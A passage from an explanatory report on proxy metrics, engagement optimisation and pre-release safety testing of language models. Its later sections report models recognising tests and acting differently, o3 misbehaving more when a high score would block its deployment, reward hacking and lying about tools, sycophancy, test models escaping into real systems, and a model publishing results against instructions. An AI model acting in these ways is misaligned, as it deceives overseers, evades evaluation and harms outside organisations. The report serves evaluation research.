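meaning that once S and X are known, W gives no further information about Y. In causal terms, the treatment must affect the outcome only through the short-run measures. As *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out, the condition also requires that nothing unmeasured influences both the short-run measures and the outcome.

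A single measure rarely meets this condition, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several. They take a second set of data, on people whose long-run outcomes are already known, and use it to estimate the average outcome for each combination of early results and background:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x].

This prediction is the surrogate index. The researcher computes it for everyone in the new experiment, and the difference between the two groups' averages is the estimated long-run effect. Besides surrogacy, the method requires random assignment or something equivalent, and the link between early and late results must be the same in both datasets.

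Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California that had tracked people for nine years. They set aside the long-run results from Riverside and used data from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego to learn how early results related to later ones. An index built from the first six quarters came close to the programme's measured long-run effect, and its standard errors for employment were 35% smaller. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) applied the method to a business, where estimates from the index were indistinguishable after the first month from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. A targeting policy optimised directly for the first one to six months of revenue did not detectably beat the status quo.

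The method can also get the sign of an effect wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company changes its assistant to give less complete answers. Users have to ask more follow-up questions, so messages per user in the first week rise from 20 to 23. In past data, each extra message in the first week went with 0.2 more days of use in the sixth month, so the index predicts a gain of 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 days. But the poorer answers also reduce users' trust, which lowers use in the sixth month by 1.0 day and doesn't show up in the message count. The true effect is 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4 days. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. Microsoft saw a similar pattern when it deliberately made Bing's search results worse. According to Sigerson and colleagues, users put more effort into refining their queries, gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

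The figure of 0.2 days may be wrong. People with more free time send more messages and also stay longer, so free time may explain much of the link between messages and retention. If an extra message causes only 0.05 more days of use, the predicted gain shrinks from 0.6 to 0.15, even without counting the lost trust. Sigerson and colleagues describe a 21-month experiment on advertising at the music service Pandora in which estimates based on past behaviour were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

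Athey and colleagues note that they can't tell from their two datasets whether surrogacy fails, because one lacks the outcome and the other lacks the treatment. They suggest building a library of indices that researchers have checked against long-run results. The industry experts also concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, though few platforms have run enough of them to build an index from experiments alone.

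### Learning from past experiments

A company with hundreds of finished experiments can look at which short-run measures tended to move with the long-run outcome. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, do this with 307 A/B tests from an industrial recommendation system. They define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its measured effect in a new experiment and the true effect on the long-run outcome. In slightly simplified notation, this is

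quality = r / √(1 + σ²/(nv)).

Here r is the correlation, across experiments, between the true effect on the proxy and the true effect on the outcome, and v is how much the true effect on the proxy varies from one experiment to the next. The noise in a single experiment is σ²/n, which shrinks as the number of users, n, grows.

The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the experiment. Suppose clicks have r = 0.4 and return visits have r = 0.8, and in a test with a million users the ratio of noise to true variation is 0.5 for clicks and 15 for return visits. Clicks score 0.33 and return visits only 0.20. With 100 million users, both ratios are a hundred times smaller, so clicks score 0.40 and return visits 0.75. A team with fewer users may be right to use a cruder measure.

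Chance can distort estimates of r. If one group happens to get a few more heavy users, its clicks and return visits both go up, so the two measures appear to agree even when the change did nothing. Tripuraneni and colleagues fit a statistical model that separates this shared noise from the true effects. They then weight a combination of proxies as an investor would weight a portfolio, limiting the total weight on measures that largely duplicate each other. They tested the result on experiments they had not used to fit it.

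| Measure | Sensitivity | Proxy score | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| New combination | 0.181 | 0.666 | 0.302 |
| Combination from an earlier method | 0.182 | 0.611 | 0.279 |
| Metric 1 alone | 0.062 | 0.611 | 0.174 |
| Metric 2 alone | 0.368 | 0.222 | 0.258 |
| Metric 3 alone | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.030 |

Sensitivity is the share of tests in which the measure gave a statistically significant result. The proxy score rises when the measure and the long-run outcome are both significant in the same direction, and falls when they are significant in opposite directions. The new combination does best overall, but its quality is still only 0.302. Under the paper's assumptions, the measured effect would have the same sign as the true long-run effect about 60% of the time. Launch decisions should be more reliable than this, because the figure includes many experiments with effects too small to act on,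 but 60% is still low for a method that draws on 307 past experiments.

The approach also assumes that a new experiment resembles the old ones. A participant in the 2026 workshop described how a team could break that assumption. If past tests show that users active on day 7 are usually active on day 60, the team might send everybody a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 then goes up, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60. This is Goodhart's law again, except that the staff are exploiting the measure.

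Chou deals with the case where a team can see both the proxy and the outcome it really cares about, which companies call the north star. The blended measure is

Z = aP + (1 − a)Y,

where P and Y are now the measured effects on the proxy and the north star, and a is a weight between 0 and 1. As the experiment grows, the best value of a falls towards zero, so a very large test should go by the north star alone. Netflix has applied the method to one of its experimentation programmes.

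### How often short experiments mislead

Netflix has also published one of the more reassuring results. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used the first 14 days of 200 A/B tests of personalisation algorithms, with 1,098 test groups, to predict effects over 63 days. The predictions led to the same statistical conclusions as the full data about 95% of the time. Of the changes Netflix would have launched based on the predictions, 79% had a significant positive effect over the full period and none had a significant negative effect. Of the changes it would have launched based on the full data, the predictions identified 65%. Shorter tests let a company run more of them, and Zhang and colleagues calculate that running about 53% more would make up for the missed successes.

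The 95% agreement is less impressive than it sounds because much of it comes from tests that showed no significant effect in either reading, as most of the tests did. The first 14 days also count towards the 63-day average, which raises the agreement. Two months is still a short time for a product that people use for years.

Participants in the 2026 workshop nevertheless agreed that a short-run gain seldom turns into a long-run loss, and thought the published literature exaggerates the danger because reversals make better stories. They admitted that systematic evidence is scarce, partly because companies end obviously bad experiments early. The size of an effect changes more often than its sign. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily active users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If it approaches that size exponentially, a seven-day test measures only about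 15% of the final effect.

The reversals that do happen are concentrated in a few areas, such as pricing, games that charge players too aggressively, and changes to the signals that measure content quality. A quality signal labels an item, for example as clickbait, spam or reliable news, regardless of who is looking at it. Many participants in the earlier workshop had found that low-quality items attract more engagement, especially in politics and health. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content the closer it comes to breaking Facebook's rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it.

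Facebook once removed some of the quality signals for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more views of posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had overtaken that of the comparison group after three months. Facebook also tried sending people only the notifications that seemed relevant to them. Time spent on the service fell at first but was higher after a year. In each case, a two-week A/B test would probably have favoured the version that did worse in the end.

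Most large platforms now give quality signals substantial weight in ranking. Participants in the 2024 workshop generally believed that many of these signals improve long-term retention, but they had found no agreed way to set the weights. Setting them by experiment would require many large, long tests, and data on past behaviour have the same problem with free time as the example above.

### Coming back is not the same as benefiting

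All these checks compare short-run use with long-run use or revenue. A company that passed them all would know which version keeps people coming back, but not whether the product is good for them.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to a party where a guest absent-mindedly empties a bowl of crisps. The host concludes that the guest loves crisps and refills the bowl, while the guest was hoping someone would take it away. In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each item, the reflective side still wants more with probability q. The impulsive side carries on regardless with probability p, which they call the content's "moreishness". If an item is worth v on average to the reflective side while its interest lasts, and the time spent on it is worth W elsewhere, a visit has

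expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

With W = 1, v = 1.5, q = 0.8 and p = 0, the average visit lasts five items and gives a benefit of 2.5. The platform then finds content that lengthens the average visit to six items, a 20% gain in an A/B test. If the new content holds the user's considered interest for longer, raising q to 0.83, the benefit rises to 3. If it is only more moreish, raising p to 0.5, the benefit falls to 1.5. Session length is the same in both cases. If p keeps rising, the company sees engagement climb steadily until visits average 7.5 items, when the benefit reaches zero and the user quits altogether.

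Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants only to make its users happy, so the harm in their model comes from treating behaviour as preference rather than from greed. Engagement isn't always misleading, because for some kinds of content, moreishness (the pull to keep consuming) and real value rise together up to a point. The model is theoretical and simplifies users, and it doesn't estimate how often real products go past that point.

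*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) audited Twitter's ranking algorithm. In February 2023, 806 users installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each user followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

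The tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger than the newest tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD), and more partisanship and hostility to political opponents, by 0.24 SD each. They also made users feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 SD. Users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall, by 0.06 SD, and preferred the newest tweets only for political content, by 0.18 SD. Twitter's own tests had shown that people spend more time on the service with the ranking algorithm, so time spent and stated preference conflicted, at least for political content.

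Milli and colleagues then re-ranked the roughly 20 tweets each person had seen, using that person's own answers about what they wanted to see. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. It had about as much hostility towards opponents as before. Asking people what they want therefore has its own drawback, though breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets removed much of it. The audit covers a single point in time, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram that lasted up to three months found no significant effect of ranking on users' hostility towards the other party.

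Alignment researchers contributed to much of this work. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which studies alignment, funded the Twitter audit, and Micah Carroll, one of the auditors, later helped run the experiments that trained chatbots on simulated thumbs-up clicks. Jonathan Stray, of the same centre, contributed to both industry workshop papers. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), a synthesis of work across disciplines, has 21 authors with 16 different affiliations. Milli and colleagues also describe newer ranking methods, including one that counts passive engagement only to the extent that it predicts what users say they want, and another based on when people choose to return.

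### The case for engagement

Companies can answer that engagement shows what people choose when they are free to leave. When Facebook and Instagram gave users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over the next three months. The chronological feeds also had 70% more posts from untrustworthy sources on Facebook and 20% more on Instagram, because the normal ranking includes quality signals. Only between 1% and 10% of Twitter users opted out of its algorithmic feed.

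The alternatives also have weaknesses. Few people answer surveys, so platforms train models to predict the answers, and one platform reported that these predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real answers. Small changes in wording also matter. For example, "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" get significantly different answers. Broad measures such as well-being are even worse, because ranking changes typically move them by less than 0.05 standard deviations (SD) over one to six months. Detecting a change of 0.01 SD with the same kind of test as in the Netflix example would require over 120,000 answers in each group.

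Some of these arguments are weaker than they look. Opt-out rates are weak evidence of preference because most people never change their settings. At Meta, 0.72% of users hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35% kept them hidden when that was the default. Engagement data are also biased because a small share of users often produces most of the clicks, whereas a survey can go to a random sample. Five of the seven platforms at the 2024 workshop already used survey answers about individual items. In a 15-day test, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether users would call them worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. So there is a good case for keeping engagement as one measure, but not for relying on it alone.

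### The same metrics in chatbots

Chatbot companies have adopted many of these measures. OpenAI's A/B tests track thumbs-up clicks and usage patterns, and the sycophantic GPT-4o update did well in those tests. Meta has gone further in making engagement the goal. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta tuned the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger over 15 versions. The main reward came from annotators who picked the more engaging of two responses. The team filtered out pairs that differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model wouldn't simply learn to favour length or emojis. The team also tried to predict users' behaviour, but found the data noisy. In the end it used two such predictions to select training examples: whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, and whether they would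 give a thumbs-up.

Seven of the eight models that Meta released after the public launch beat the baseline in seven-day A/B tests, by up to 8.8% in what the company calls engagement breadth and 19.4% in engagement depth. A week is too short to show whether people who talked more to the models' characters were later glad they had.

Makers of more specialised products use similar measures. *SAGE* (2026) describes how Slingshot AI improves the system prompt of Ash, a mental-health support chatbot. Staff first discard any version that does worse on offline tests of safety or sycophancy, then compare the rest mainly by how many users return the next day. *SAGE* defends this partly by arguing that enough people must return before anyone can measure a clinical benefit. That is reasonable for a young product, but some users may stay away because they feel better. *SkillChain* (2026) tracks return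 visits to a shopping assistant, time spent on the response page and the share of responses that users scroll through to the end. *Sports Agent* (2026) reports that seven-day retention for a sports-data chatbot rose to 2.39 times its earlier level after a series of updates. But it compared two separate months instead of randomly assigned groups, and interest in sport changes with the season.

*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which a new version of an assistant raised retention by 2.15 percentage points after one day and 2.60 after seven, without increasing the time people spent in conversation. Users expressed appreciation about 40% more often and disagreed about 16% less often, but there was no significant change in how often they gained an insight. These results could mean that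 the assistant became more helpful or that it became more agreeable.

Researchers can still mostly only infer whether the lessons from recommender systems apply to chatbots. Sigerson and colleagues say only that "a similar problem may exist for chatbots". There is reason to expect a worse problem, because short experiments on feeds are least reliable when a change affects the quality of the content, and nearly every update to a chatbot's model or prompt does that. A good answer can also end a conversation early, so a measure of conversation depth may penalise it, as query counts would have done at Bing.

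For companionship, the concern is closer to the one about moreish content. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) finds that conversations continue for more than twice as long, on average, after the user or the chatbot expresses romantic interest. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users over time and found that those who used companion chatbots more heavily at the start also used them more heavily later, and that this sustained use was associated with slightly lower well-being. Both findings are correlations, and the second is small and only just statistically significant. But if either reflects a real effect, an A/B test that counts messages would record the harm as an improvement.

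*Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for well-being, proposes asking willing users how they are doing days or weeks after a conversation. Companies would first use the answers for evaluation and later, if they prove valid, for training. Experience with recommender systems suggests that general questions about life satisfaction will rarely detect the effect of a single update. One platform at the 2024 workshop advised that "a narrow scope works", since it had managed to reduce unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers but found it very hard to raise their general well-being. *Position* also suggests measuring outcomes specific to the decision a user was facing. Asking users later whether the advice turned out well would probably be more sensitive to a change in the model than asking about their lives in general.

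## Why tests before release mispredict behaviour in use

Offline evaluations have a mixed record of predicting how a model will behave in use. OpenAI's missed GPT-4o's sycophancy because none of them tested for it. Even a test of the right behaviour can mislead, because its prompts may differ from those that users send, and the model may detect that it is being tested and act differently.

### Hard prompts and ordinary traffic

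An evaluation usually measures only failures that somebody has already thought of. Laboratories write new tests as they learn of new failures, but this is slow, and a new model can fail in ways no earlier model did.

Evaluators also pick prompts that are likely to cause trouble. This is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, since nearly all real conversations are harmless and a random sample would mostly waste the evaluators' time. It is a poor way to estimate how often a model misbehaves in use. If requests of kind k make up a share sₖ of all traffic, and the model fails on a fraction fₖ of them, its overall failure rate is

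r = s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + … + sₙfₙ,

and a test built from hard prompts measures only a few of the f's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that openly violent requests make up 0.1% of traffic. A new model halves its failures on these, from 10% to 5%, but its failures on everything else rise from 0.01% to 0.02%. The test shows a large improvement, while the overall rate goes up from 20 to 25 per 100,000.

Figures from OpenAI show similar reversals. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports test results and real rates of misbehaviour for four GPT-5-series models. The company's "Challenging Prompts" tests reuse real prompts that made earlier models misbehave.

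| Behaviour | New release | Failures on challenging prompts | Rate in use, per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | GPT-5.1 | 1.8% → 4.1% | 35.2 → 19.7 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | GPT-5.2 | 4.1% → 2.1% | 19.7 → 24.9 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | GPT-5.4 | 2.1% → 2.9% | 24.9 → 15.9 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | GPT-5.4 | 7.7% → 0.0% | 13.2 → 11.4 |
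| Hateful content | GPT-5.4 | 2.1% → 5.7% | 17.8 → 39.0 |

For violent wrongdoing, the test results and the real rate moved in opposite directions at all three releases, though the rise with GPT-5.2 is small enough to be chance. For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 got a perfect test score but still helped with it in ordinary use almost as often as its predecessor. The test results and the real rate moved in the same direction for hateful content.

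### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Williams and colleagues measured it by showing GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asking whether each came from ordinary use or from an evaluation. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of standard tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. The tests included scheming scenarios, public mathematics and programming problems, and problems OpenAI had kept private. Judging by its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled involved users who were informally testing the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

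A model that can identify a test when asked won't necessarily consider the question unprompted, so the team also searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Remarks that it was in an alignment evaluation appeared in 1.2% and 26.8% of samples from two groups of alignment tests, compared with 0.018% of production traffic. "Metagaming", meaning any reasoning about grading, reward or oversight, appeared in 62% and 76% of samples from the same tests and in 0.12% of production traffic.

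*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), from the research programme LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, found that tests were somewhat harder for models to recognise than in OpenAI's results. The team gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They scored each model by the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, whereas OpenAI's figures would work out at about 0.97. The difference may arise because Li and colleagues used public chats and coding sessions, some of which perhaps look more like tests than typical ChatGPT traffic does. In each of the three commercial families tested, the newest model scored highest.

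It is less clear whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models had a gap of more than 1% between their compliance when observed and when unobserved, and another which found that a model's behaviour changes little when it voices suspicion. By contrast, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which replicated evaluation awareness in 37 open models, reports that its internal signals persist when prompts are reworded and that researchers can manipulate them directly.

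Some of the most detailed evidence comes from OpenAI's o3 model. In a March 2026 post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya tracked o3 through reinforcement learning that came before any safety training. The share of alignment-test samples in which o3 remarked on being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training contained no alignment tests. Earlier work had shown that these remarks influenced how often the finished model misbehaved.

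Metagaming doesn't always lead to good behaviour. In one scenario, o3 found out that a high score would block its deployment. Between the end of that training stage and release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of samples, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In a scenario about falsifying logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% over the same period, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether alignment training succeeded, so that o3 behaves well for the intended reasons, or whether o3 learned to stop writing its calculations down.

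Some outside evaluators now doubt their own results. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had early access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 2026. According to the newsletter Transformer, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", because Astra so often voiced awareness of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an earlier case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue any alignment assessment for the same reason.

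### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues propose replacing invented prompts with real ones, a method they call deployment simulation. Suppose a company already runs model Y and wants to release model X. After removing account details and other identifying information, it takes a uniform random sample of user messages from recent conversations with Y. For each message, it keeps only the conversation up to and including that message, called the prefix, and has model X write the next reply.

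An automated audit searches these new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on the company's list. Staff add any that matter, then finalise a grader for each category, which is a prompt telling another model what to look for. The share of replies that a grader flags becomes the forecast rate for that category. If the company releases X, it runs the same graders on real conversations with X and compares the two rates.

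Let r(X → Y) be the rate of some misbehaviour when X continues conversations taken from Y, and r(X) the rate once X is in use. The multiplicative error of the forecast is

E = max{ r(X → Y) / r(X), r(X) / r(X → Y) },

so a perfect forecast scores 1, and forecasting 5 or 20 per 100,000 when the truth is 10 scores 2 either way. A count of zero would make the ratio infinite. To avoid that, the team estimates a rate from K flagged replies out of N as (K + ½)/(N + 1).

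The team applied this to about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Of the 20 categories it tracked, eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment or the encouragement of delusions, and most of the other nine were kinds of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. All the conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and API traffic, so the results may not carry over to the products that deployers build. But the method doesn't require access to a model's weights, so a deployer with its own logs could replay them before switching to a new model.

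Real prefixes remove most of the cues that reveal a test. GPT-5.2 judged 5.1% of simulated conversations to be evaluations, nearly the same share as for real ones. This result calls for some caution, because Li and colleagues found that transcripts written by Claude models looked more like real use to every model that judged them, whichever company had made the judge. Even after another model regenerated up to nine of the final messages, the identity of the original writer explained 8 to 11% of the variation in the judges' scores. In a simulated deployment, the old model's replies also stay in the prefix, where the new model can read them. OpenAI's comparison couldn't have detected this problem, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. Successive models from one company may write so similarly that the problem hardly matters.

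### How the forecasts turned out

Among the behaviours that Challenging Prompts also covered, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%) and Challenging Prompts predicted seven (54%). Three of the six changes that Challenging Prompts missed were on extremism, where no model had failed any challenging prompt. The test therefore showed no change between models and gave no prediction, which the team counted as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation got nine out of ten right and Challenging Prompts seven. Over all 27 changes, large and small, the simulation got 20 right and Challenging Prompts 16.

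The sizes of the forecasts were also roughly right. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's summary of the work, gives a median error of 1.5. Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates, on a logarithmic scale, over 60 pairs of category and model. But almost any sensible forecast would correlate strongly with the actual rates, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for reusing the rates of GPT-5.2.

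The team had registered a test of exactly this comparison. Hypothesis H1 was that the simulation would beat the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 had. To score a forecast p, the team used

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N,

where K is now the number of replies flagged among N from real use. The score is lower the less surprising the forecast makes the outcome. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66), so the data gave no support to H1. A few common behaviours dominate that average.

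| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

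*Rates per 100,000 replies.*

The forecast for lying about tools is impressive because it predicted a threefold increase almost exactly. The forecast for emotional reliance would have reassured OpenAI just before the rate more than doubled. The simulation covers only one reply, so it can't capture how a user and a model influence each other over many turns, though the team says simulating more turns brought no meaningful improvement in early trials.

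Williams and colleagues explain the result on H1 partly by noting that many rates hardly changed between the two models, which makes the old rate hard to beat. The simulation came closer than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only three of the other nine. This is a fair explanation, but a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change, so it can't tell which forecasts to rely on.

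The only forecasts that OpenAI made before a release also had the weakest results. The team registered this first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The first set didn't significantly beat either the old rates or estimates based on Challenging Prompts (p = 0.64 and 0.13). The second set initially seemed to beat the Challenging Prompts estimates clearly (p = 0.006), but correcting an error in how the team had calculated those estimates raised the p-value to 0.047. Since the team made this correction after seeing the outcomes, the paper warns against calling the result confirmatory. It also discloses that a mistyped baseline had made the simulation look better than it should have in the comparison with the old rates.

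OpenAI supplied the conversations, chose the categories and used GPT-5 to grade its own models. The graders had passed earlier validation, but any error they make consistently would not show up in these figures. If a grader misses half of all lies both in the simulation and in real use, the forecast will look accurate while the true rate is twice as high. Some categories also depend on a readable chain of thought, because a grader can recognise a deliberate invention only if the model's reasoning shows that it was deliberate.

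### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. The model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had searched the web. The result may well be right, but the user could think it came from a source. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, which suggests that some part of training rewarded the appearance of searching.

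OpenAI later ran its audit on a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1 and found that doing so before release would have revealed calculator hacking, which no standard test was designed to detect. This is the best evidence that the method can find new kinds of failure, though it comes from a single behaviour that was fairly common and that the company already knew about. The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, so OpenAI couldn't use that release to check whether the simulation would have caught one.

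For GPT-5.4 the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Reusing the old rate would have been wrong by a factor of about three, not 21. To find out where such errors come from, the team also had GPT-5.4 continue GPT-5.4's own conversations, which is possible only after release. The ratio of forecast to outcome then splits into two parts:

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)].

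The first bracket is the prefix error, which arises because people talked to GPT-5.2 about different things or in different ways. The second is the environment error, caused by differences between the simulated software and the real product. If one bracket is above 1 and the other is below 1, the two errors partly cancel.

The largest errors came mainly from the environment rather than from changes in what users ask. With a perfect environment, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator hacking error. The team suspects the software it used to generate replies, which differed from the production version, and says it has since dealt with this. Calculator hacking depends on a browser tool, so an imperfect copy of the product could easily misrepresent how often it happens. If the diagnosis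 is right, much of the error is an engineering problem, but the paper contains no new ChatGPT forecasts to confirm it. The prefix error should shrink if a company samples its most recent conversations, because rates of misbehaviour also vary within a single deployment.

### Simulating the tools of a coding agent

The environment matters even more for agents. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, reading files, running programs and sending requests over a network. Each result depends on the state of the outside world at that moment, which a company can't easily recreate weeks later. The company can't test an unreleased model on live systems either, because the test could cause the damage it is meant to predict.

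Williams and colleagues had another language model play the part of the tools. When the agent issues a command, this simulator makes up a plausible result. They gave it several kinds of help:

- the record of the original task, so that identical commands get identical results, including the original failures
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it can actually run commands that need nothing from outside
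- a database of past tool calls and the responses to them
- read-only access to some network services.

They tested the simulator on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had done with the company's coding agent, Codex. A judge based on GPT-5.4 was shown a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the extra help and 49.5% when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The judge may have been weak, though the researchers tried to strengthen it over eight rounds. More direct evidence is that rates of misbehaviour in simulated GPT-5.4 tasks were close to those in real ones. However, the record of the original task helps less when a new model acts very differently from the old one.

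OpenAI used this set-up to forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave inside the company, and found it more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. The company has kept using the method. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misalignment as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks.

### When a test reaches real organisations

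Evaluators usually assume that a model's actions in a test have no effects outside it. In 2026 that assumption failed at two laboratories. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried* reports that OpenAI models in a cyber capabilities test left their isolated environment and got into a database belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that models it was testing had also reached real organisations.

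These failures did harm, and they also make tests harder to interpret. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it has inferred that its actions have no consequences. Evaluators might reasonably discount such behaviour if the environment is sealed, but otherwise a model that mistakes a real system for part of the exercise can do real damage. The people running the test may be slow to notice because they have made the same mistake.

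In a separate incident the same month, an unreleased OpenAI model built for long tasks published its test results despite instructions to keep them private. OpenAI paused the model's internal use and turned the failures it had seen into new evaluations, arguing that useful tests should match real work in the mix and length of tasks. It reports that improving the model on these evaluations made it behave more safely in production. Tests built from past failures have the same bias as challenging prompts, so they still poorly predict how often a model will fail, though they can evidently help developers identify what to fix.

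### Failures too rare to sample

However realistic a simulation is, its size limits what it can find. If a grader flags nothing in n independent samples, the highest rate p that remains plausible, at the usual 95% level, satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

If a test of 100,000 samples finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be 0.003%. In a product with 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 3,000 failures a day.

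OpenAI reached almost the same figure with a stricter method. Its third registered hypothesis was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misalignment at a rate of about 0.003% or more. The team had about 700,000 real conversations, but assumed that its audit would reliably detect a new behaviour only if it occurred at least ten times. At a rate of 0.00286%, a behaviour would occur 20 times on average, and the chance of it occurring fewer than ten times is about 0.5%. The team allowed for up to ten new behaviours, which brings the total risk of missing one to 5%. It didn't measure whether the audit detects every behaviour that occurs at least ten times.

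Now take a failure that happens once in ten million conversations. The chance of seeing it at least once in a million samples is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 10%,

yet at 100 million conversations a day it would happen about ten times daily. To have a 95% chance of seeing it even once, the company would need 30 million samples. OpenAI puts the practical floor for its own experiments at about one in 200,000 messages, which in the same product would be 500 failures a day, even if each conversation held only one message. Whether that is tolerable depends on the failure. It would be a nuisance if the model were inventing restaurant reviews and a disaster if it were giving usable help with a chemical weapon.

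A company can measure lower failure rates by oversampling the conversations where failures are more likely and correcting for it afterwards. Suppose all the failures occur in conversations about one subject, which makes up a thousandth of the traffic, and the model fails in one in 10,000 of those. The overall rate is then one in ten million. A sample of 100,000 conversations on that subject should contain about ten failures, and multiplying the measured rate by a thousandth gives the overall rate. But the company has to know which subject to sample, and it needs enough logs. Even a product with 100 million conversations a day would take a full day to produce 100,000 on that subject.

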